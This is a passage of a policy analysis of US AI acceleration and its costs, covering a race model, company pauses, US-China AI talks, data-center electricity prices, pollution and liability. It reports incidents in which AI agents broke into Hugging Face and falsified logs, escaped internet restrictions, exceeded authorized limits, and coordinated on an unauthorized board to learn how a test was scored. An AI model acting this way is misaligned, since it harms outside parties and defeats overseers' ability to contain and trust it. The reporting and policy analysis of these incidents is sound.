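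These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that disaster is certain without precautions, that only one team wins and that every team feels the same enmity. Its teams cannot negotiate or copy one another, and they do not revise their choices during the race. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although a company that skips them may have to stop work if its systems break into other people's computers.

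The relation between a lead and how much caution it allows is more useful than the numbers. If complete precaution would take ten months of work, a developer six months ahead has a lead of 0.6 and could do at most six tenths of that work against a rival with an enmity of 1. The American lead of roughly six to eight months is barely enough for Aschenbrenner's six-month pause and too short for a year-long one.

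### Provoking a race, or losing one

American policy can also change the size of the lead. Rendall and colleagues argue that even if China is not racing to superintelligence now, it may feel compelled to start if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. China would then put more resources behind its laboratories, which would shrink the American lead, and would probably come to see an American victory as a greater threat, which would raise what the model calls enmity. Both changes would leave the leader less room for caution.

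They think the United States could lose the race, the rivalry could lead to war, or people could lose control of the AI that either side builds. A government that feared a permanent disadvantage might attack first, and Taiwan, with its chip factories, is already a possible cause of war. They acknowledge reasons for doubt, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and attacking a nuclear power's data centers would be extremely risky.

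They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. Accepting such a risk is close to an enmity of 1.

The usual reply is that restraint without verification rewards the less careful side, and the model supports this. In the earlier example, the leader is at 1.0 and the rival at 0.7. If the leader alone raises its precaution to 0.5, its score falls to 0.5, and the rival can win with a precaution of just under 0.2. The chance of disaster is then about 80 percent, up from 70 percent before the leader's change.

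Verifying an agreement would be hard. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They therefore put more hope in sharing safety research. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because neither country wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal. Sharing a safety technique requires no inspectors, but it helps only if developers lack knowledge, and it does not give them time to use the technique.

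Events through November 2026 have not confirmed the provocation argument. Two years after the US-China Commission called for a race, there is still no public sign that the Chinese government has adopted AGI as its goal, though it may be too soon to tell. The United States has also not consistently behaved as if it were racing; Rendall and colleagues themselves cite the permission to sell H200s as evidence of this.

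The reply has no clear test either, because neither country has tried restraint on its own for a long period. The closest cases are the short pauses at American companies.

### The calls to slow down

In July 2026 a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" called for slower development. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the same case in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for gaining "an extra year or two". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

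Amodei could not achieve the other two steps alone. A unilateral delay of a year or two could use up the American lead. Amodei has argued for two ways around this problem. One is an agreement under which China also slows down, and the other is to lengthen the lead by withholding chips from China, as he had urged in July.

Slowing down might shorten the American lead by less time than the delay itself. If American companies released new models more slowly, Chinese developers would have fewer to distill, and they would still have far less computing power. A year's delay might therefore shorten the lead by several months instead of twelve, but nobody knows how many.

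Trump answered with the race argument. In mid-September he said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues) and promised that the United States would keep leading China. On 26 September, at the end of a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. Three days later he and six companies signed a voluntary accord on safeguards that did not commit them to slowing down.

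His tone changed somewhat after he met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told reporters the next day that the trouble with superintelligence was that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", though he gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called the announcement a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China lead.

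Trump probably had not changed his mind about speed. In the same period he declared that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The administration prefers the term "superintelligence", or "SI", for AI in general.

The calls continued after the summit. On 22 November Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that researchers would have to leave the "default path" if people were to keep control of superintelligence. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development.

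Trump cited competition with China as one reason for refusing to slow down, but he would probably have refused without it. He had opposed AI regulation since his campaign, and he wanted the investment and the data centers. The race argument may have mattered more to people who were less certain than he was. A legislator who worried about AI but also feared China would find it harder to support a pause that applied only to American companies.

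### What the companies paused

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it had stopped for two weeks the part of this training meant to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

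In September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. The company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

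Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused without a treaty and without any assurance that Chinese laboratories would stop too. This is evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, that American developers cannot accept any delay. The pauses were short compared with the lead over China, so they are consistent with the model. The model explains less well why each company risked falling behind the other. Probably their own systems had become a danger to outsiders and a liability to the companies, so continuing at full speed was no longer the obvious way to win.

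The pauses are much weaker evidence of whether companies would accept a long slowdown. Companies stopped particular kinds of work in response to particular failures and continued other development, including Anthropic's training of unreleased models. Pausing part of a company's training for a few weeks probably delays AGI by less than a few weeks, because the company can move researchers and compute to other projects.

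### What the two governments agreed

American officials also cited the US lead in AI as a reason to talk to China. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected to put American practices and values into the rules and then spread them around the world.

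The two governments held talks on AI before the Washington summit in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, described the wider economic consultations as candid and constructive. At the summit, the governments agreed to keep discussing AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel.

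The two governments described the talks differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet again by November, and said both sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported.

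In a speech before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes him on this in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

The accounts of Shenzhen differ more. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first describes the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and later "major" operations, a much narrower promise.

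Xi wanted China and the United States to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks, according to a Xinhua report cited in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Status in late November 2026 |
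|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | Agreed in September |
| Warnings about incidents | A direct channel | Confirmed | Agreed in September, without a clear public definition of an incident |
| Tests before release | An expected exchange of best practices | General call to guard against safety risks | An aim for the talks |
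| Military decisions | Humans always involved | AI should stay under human control | Reported by Bessent, absent from written statements |
| "Joint guardrails" | Announced by Trump | General call for coordination on safety | No public details |

The military understanding has a precedent in Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more operations, but it is less clear what it requires, because a commander could approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, officers under wartime pressure could come to rely on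 whatever the machine recommends.

The incident channel is more practical, but it also needs domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. California's SB 53 already requires such reports from the largest developers, but the FRONTIER Act was still a bill.

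None of the publicly described agreements limits how fast either country trains or releases AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship could support. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That would make a joint slowdown especially hard to negotiate, because a training freeze would preserve the American lead, and Beijing would have little reason to accept that without something in return.

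The competition also continued during the talks. The US Commerce Department announced its restrictions on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

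### How much delay was at stake

A delay of a year or two would be three to six times as long as the most that Trump's resource and regulatory measures might save, which is about four months, and 12 to 24 times as long as the more likely saving of one month. This comparison overstates the race argument's effect, because the delay might not have happened even without the argument. The argument's average effect is the length of the delay multiplied by how much the argument reduced the chance of that delay.

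If the race argument removed a 10 percent chance of a one-year delay, it brought AGI forward by 1.2 months on average. The effect would exceed the four-month figure only if the argument removed more than a one-in-three chance of such a delay. That seems too high for 2026, because Trump opposed a slowdown for other reasons, companies were competing with one another, and no one had a way to verify a joint limit with China. A reasonable guess is 5 to 20 percent, which gives an average effect of about 0.6 to 2.4 months for a one-year delay and twice that for a two-year delay.

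The likely average loss of time is therefore similar to that from the resource measures, but the possible loss is much larger. The race argument could also matter more after an AI accident that killed many people, because voters and companies might then support a long pause, and fear of China would be one of the main remaining reasons against it.

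## Who bears the risks

People who neither build nor sell AI may pay part of the cost of its development, live beside the pollution, be injured by an AI product, or be harmed in a large accident or attack. These burdens existed before Trump returned to office, and the industry's growth has added more to them than his policies have. His policies added to them most clearly by keeping old power plants open at customers' expense and by ending a duty to tell the government about dangerous systems.

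### How data centers raise household bills

PJM Interconnection runs the electricity grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. It holds auctions for capacity, which is a promise to have a power plant available when demand is highest. PJM forecasts peak demand, normally three years ahead, adds a reserve, and accepts plant owners' offers from the cheapest upward until it has enough. Every owner whose offer is accepted receives the price of the last offer PJM needed. The companies that supply homes and businesses pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

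Suppose a region needs 100 power plants and pays each owner $30, for a total of $3,000. A new data center then raises the need to 101 plants, and the owner of the last one wants $300. The region now pays all 101 owners that price, for a total of $30,300. A 1 percent rise in demand has increased the bill about tenfold, and most of the increase falls on customers who use no more power than before.

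PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. In the three auctions since, it has been between $325 and $333, and temporary caps kept it from going higher, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by 17 to 20 percent in 2025, partly because of the rise in capacity prices.

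Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors the markets of the grid operator PJM, recalculated PJM's capacity auctions without data centers. Its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) found that data centers had raised payments for the year beginning in June 2026 by $7.27 billion, or 82 percent, but had raised the amount of capacity PJM bought by only 0.7 percent. Data centers accounted for $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion in charges over four auctions, the company's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive. PJM (2025) likewise attributed to data centers nearly 5,100 of the 5,250 megawatts that it added to its peak forecast between two auctions.

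Of the $6.5 billion that data centers added to the cost of the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion was for data centers not yet built, Utility Dive reported. Forecasts of their demand can be badly wrong. In the summer of 2025, extra demand from large users was 12 to 14 percent above the forecast in two of PJM's zones, while in three others none of the expected extra demand appeared. If a data center never opens, customers will still have paid for its capacity. Monitoring Analytics objected to using customers as "a free source of insurance for data centers".

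Households will pay only part of the $29.4 billion. Data centers pay for capacity too, and some utilities own plants or have contracts that shield them from the auction price, as PJM pointed out to Power Magazine. Local utilities and state commissions then divide the cost among types of customer, according to *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs* (Egan, 2026). Utility Dive (2026) reported that capacity for data centers made up $10.48 of the $116.53 wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026. A home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 a month for that capacity if its supplier passed on the average cost.

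The wholesale cost had risen by about $37 in a year, so capacity for data centers accounts for less than 30 percent of the rise. The electricity itself was the larger item, making up 63.5 percent of wholesale costs in the first half of 2026 (Monitoring Analytics, 2026). Data centers also raise the price of electricity, but the $10.48 figure does not include that effect.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) blame the grid operator, PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, they estimate that errors in its models cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy data to the industry. Lahvis and colleagues agree with the monitor about data centers but also describe delays in adding supply. New gas plants have taken an average of 7.4 years to go from application to connection agreement. These explanations are compatible, because a surge in demand raises prices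 this much only when supply cannot keep up. Bowring calculated what customers would have saved without data centers, which does not establish who is at fault.

The increase began before federal policy changed under Trump. In July 2024, PJM held the auction that raised the price ninefold, although customers only began paying that price in June 2025. The monitor's totals imply that this auction accounts for about $9.3 billion of the $29.4 billion.

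Trump has had more influence over what happened next. On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases that their data centers cause. Bowring says they cannot keep that pledge under PJM's current rules, because the auction pools everyone's demand. He wants a separate auction in which data centers without their own power plants would sign 15-year contracts for capacity. In November the monitor and state ratepayer advocates were still asking PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026). Meanwhile, the administration was reducing future supply. By mid-August it had committed about $4 billion to pay companies to stop offshore wind projects, according to Grist's *A federal judge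 just told Trump there's no 'emergency'*.

### Old power plants and a federal backstop

Federal orders directly caused the cost of running the plants that Energy Secretary Wright kept open. By the summer of 2026, keeping the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan running had cost $259 million after subtracting income from power sales, and its owner was seeking that money from customers in 11 states. In an earlier count, the plant had recovered $221 million from sales, and the owner wanted another $180 million from customers, Utility Dive reported.

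The Environmental Defense Fund, which sued over the orders, put the total cost for seven plants at more than $440 million. IEEFA, an energy research institute, estimated the cost at no less than $300 million by mid-May 2026, rising by more than $30 million a month. News From The States reported that three of the first five plants had produced no electricity under the orders, because they needed repairs or the grid didn't need their power.

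The Energy Department had cited data centers' demand as one reason to keep Campbell open. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that this was not the kind of emergency the law covers. The department had issued 21 emergency orders under that law between 1977 and 2024 and then 61 in two years, according to the National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. The law firm Benesch noted in *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) that the ruling did not settle who will ultimately pay for the plants. Even the higher cost estimate for all seven plants is only about 1.5 percent of what data centers added to costs in PJM's auctions.

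Taxpayers might have taken on a much larger risk. On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal backstop could make it cheaper to finance AI chips. OpenAI had by then committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years. If lenders charged an AI company 9 percent interest, but only 5 percent with a Treasury guarantee, the guarantee would save the company $4 billion a year on a $100 billion loan. Taxpayers would pay nothing if the company repaid the loan, but they could owe most of it if the company defaulted.

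Friar withdrew the remark that night. The next day, Sacks ruled out a bailout, adding that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed. By treating each laboratory as replaceable, he left the risk with shareholders and lenders. The race argument could have supported a rescue instead, on the grounds that the United States must not lose a leading laboratory. Nvidia later provided the guarantee that OpenAI's Ohio campus needed.

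Federal lending also supported the AI industry's electricity suppliers. On 18 November 2025, the Energy Department announced a $1 billion loan to Constellation, a power company, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island whose output Microsoft had agreed to buy for its data centers. Constellation is large and profitable, so taxpayers' risk is small, but the loan benefits Microsoft, which could have financed the restart itself.

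### Gas turbines in Memphis

xAI opened a data center in southwest Memphis in the summer of 2024, near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines. It had no air permit for them, and the county health department took the view that turbines staying in one place for less than a year did not need one.

In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, took aerial photographs of 35 turbines with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. It estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases irritate the lungs and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Tests the city commissioned in June found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they did not measure ozone. On 2 July the county issued a permit for 15 turbines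 with pollution controls.

Residents therefore lived for about a year near a gas power plant that had not gone through the review meant to limit its pollution. Nobody can easily tell which cases of asthma the plant caused or worsened, so compensation is hard to win.

Trump's acceleration policy did not cause this. The turbines were running months before he took office, while Biden's AI order was in force, and the county issued its permit three weeks before Trump signed his permitting order. xAI wanted power quickly, and local officials interpreted the rules leniently. The federal government contributed mostly by failing to act. The Environmental Protection Agency, which enforces the Clean Air Act, did not stop the turbines under either president. In January 2026, under Trump, the agency confirmed that such turbines need permits even when they are portable.

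Federal policy is much more clearly the cause of the pollution near the Campbell plant. The people of West Olive, Michigan, had expected the plant to close, but federal orders kept it running. Between the first order in May 2025 and the end of June 2026, it emitted about 1,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 2,000 tons of sulfur dioxide, according to Environmental Defense Fund figures that Grist reported. Some of the plant's power replaced output from other plants that would have polluted elsewhere.

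### What state laws add to ordinary liability

People injured by an AI product can still sue under the law that applies to any product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. She did not need an AI-specific statute to sue. The moratorium that the House passed would probably still have allowed such lawsuits, because it exempted laws that treat AI like other products.

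State AI laws add duties that apply before anyone is hurt, or rights that older law lacks:

| State law | What people would lose without it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools | A penalty for offering the tool at all | Action against people who publish the images |
| Tennessee's law on imitated voices | A clear right to sue over an AI copy of one's voice | Older protection for names and likenesses |
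| California's law on companion chatbots | Required procedures for users who mention suicide | A lawsuit after an injury |
| Colorado's replacement law | Notice that AI is helping to make an important decision | Discrimination law, for those who find out |

The Colorado law shows why notice matters. An employer may not reject applicants because of their race, whether a manager or a program makes the choice. But an applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her has little reason to suspect discrimination and no easy way to get evidence of it.

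Trump also made such cases harder in April 2025, when he told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Software usually discriminates this way, by copying patterns in old data. Rejected applicants can still sue, but a federal agency is less likely to investigate for them.

Federal policy also added one protection, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

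By late November 2026 the federal preemption campaign had not led any court to strike down a state AI law, so it had removed few protections. States may add more. Migineishvili and colleagues found AI committees in 31 states, and they cite research showing that states with such committees are more likely to pass consumer protection laws. Companies may not gain much if states lose these laws. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that unclear liability can paralyze a business. A company facing only ordinary lawsuits learns its duties case by case, as juries reach verdicts.

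### What the government no longer learns

When Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, officials lost their basis for questioning companies about their most capable models. If a developer had found during training that its model could break into the control systems of power plants, the order would have required the company to report that result, and the government could have warned utilities before anyone else had such a model. Officials now have to rely on what the company volunteers, what state law makes it publish, or their own tests of models that developers agree to share.

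The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that other companies can suffer when an AI developer's precautions fail. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. It concluded that the attackers were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

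Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until four days later, according to its technical report on the incident. OpenAI stood to benefit from the test, but Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion. A lawsuit or settlement can make the developer cover such costs when the victim is a company with lawyers and good records. This is much less likely when an attack harms thousands of people who cannot tell where it came from.

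Biden's reporting duty would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It covered plans and test results, but it set no standard for keeping agents contained and did not require companies to report accidents. California's SB 53 does require the largest developers to report accidents, but most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or a catastrophe. The attack could qualify under a separate provision on models that deceive their developers to get around controls, since the agents tried to falsify logs. That provision applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

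### A voluntary accord and a state audit law

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord goes further than the 2023 order by providing for audits, whereas the order left developers to describe their own precautions. An auditor who can inspect a test environment might notice that supposedly isolated agents can reach the internet. But a company can narrow the auditor's task, ignore the findings or leave the accord without breaking any law. It is most likely to do so when an audit would delay an important release, which is also when the public most needs the audit. The accord therefore cannot replace a duty to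 report, although it may improve the habits of companies that already want to be careful.

Illinois took a firmer approach in July by enacting a law that requires audits of large AI developers. A company cannot withdraw from a legal duty because a rival is catching up, and the duty also covers developers that would never sign an accord. How much the audits protect people depends on the standard auditors use. If they check only whether a company follows its own safety plan, a company with a weak plan can pass.

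The Illinois law is also vulnerable to federal action. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties on three subjects, including outside audits, and the Justice Department's task force could challenge the law sooner. The public would lose little if Congress replaced the law with a national audit requirement, but a court ruling against it would leave only the voluntary accord.

### The risk of falling behind China

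Supporters of acceleration can reply that these comparisons leave out the largest risk. If China gained a decisive lead in AI, Americans could face cyberattacks they could not stop, a weaker military and dependence on technology controlled by Beijing. American reporting rules and state laws would not protect them, because those rules do not bind Chinese developers. Anyone can already download a Chinese model with strong hacking abilities and cheaply remove its safeguards. A careful American developer can help to repair software before such a model appears if it is six months ahead, but not if it has fallen behind.

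On this view, higher electricity bills and occasional accidents resemble the burdens of national defense, which citizens also bear without individually agreeing to them. Supporters can add that repealing the 2023 order took away very little. Biden's order gave no official the power to stop a dangerous model, and the quarterly reports never began.

They are right about the order's weakness, and losing a lead would do the public real harm. But their argument is about how fast the United States should build, and it offers little reason to place the costs on households. The $6.3 billion that data centers added to PJM's July 2026 auction is less than 1 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest that year. If developers covered all of it by buying less compute, they would reach a given level of compute about two days later, assuming fivefold annual growth.

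Reporting would burden a company even less. Only a pause when its containment fails could seriously slow a company, but OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted pauses in 2026 while competing with China and each other.

### How much policy changed

| Burden | Before 2025 | Late 2026 | Federal decision that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Mainly investors; higher capacity prices set but not yet billed | Investors and electricity customers | Orders keeping old plants open |
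| Local harm | Neighbors of sites such as Memphis | Also neighbors of plants that were due to close | The same orders |
| Product injury | Injured people, with ordinary lawsuits and some state laws | The same people, with less federal help on discrimination | The April 2025 order on discrimination |
| Large-scale harm | The public, with some mandatory reporting | The public, relying on volunteers and state laws | The repeal of the 2023 order |

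The growth of AI explains most of the financial costs and local harm. Data centers would have raised PJM's prices under either president, and federal orders account for only a few percent of measured costs. That share would be larger if it included the power lost from canceled wind projects. For product injuries, federal policy has so far changed enforcement more than people's legal rights.

The increase in large-scale risk is harder to divide between more capable models and the repeal of the order. More capable models probably account for most of it, since the models of 2024 almost certainly could not have organized the attack on Hugging Face. But the repeal matters more as models grow, because more of them exceed the order's reporting threshold. Almost no model in use had crossed that threshold by September 2024, whereas Grok 3, which xAI released four weeks after Trump revoked the order,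 exceeded it about fourfold.
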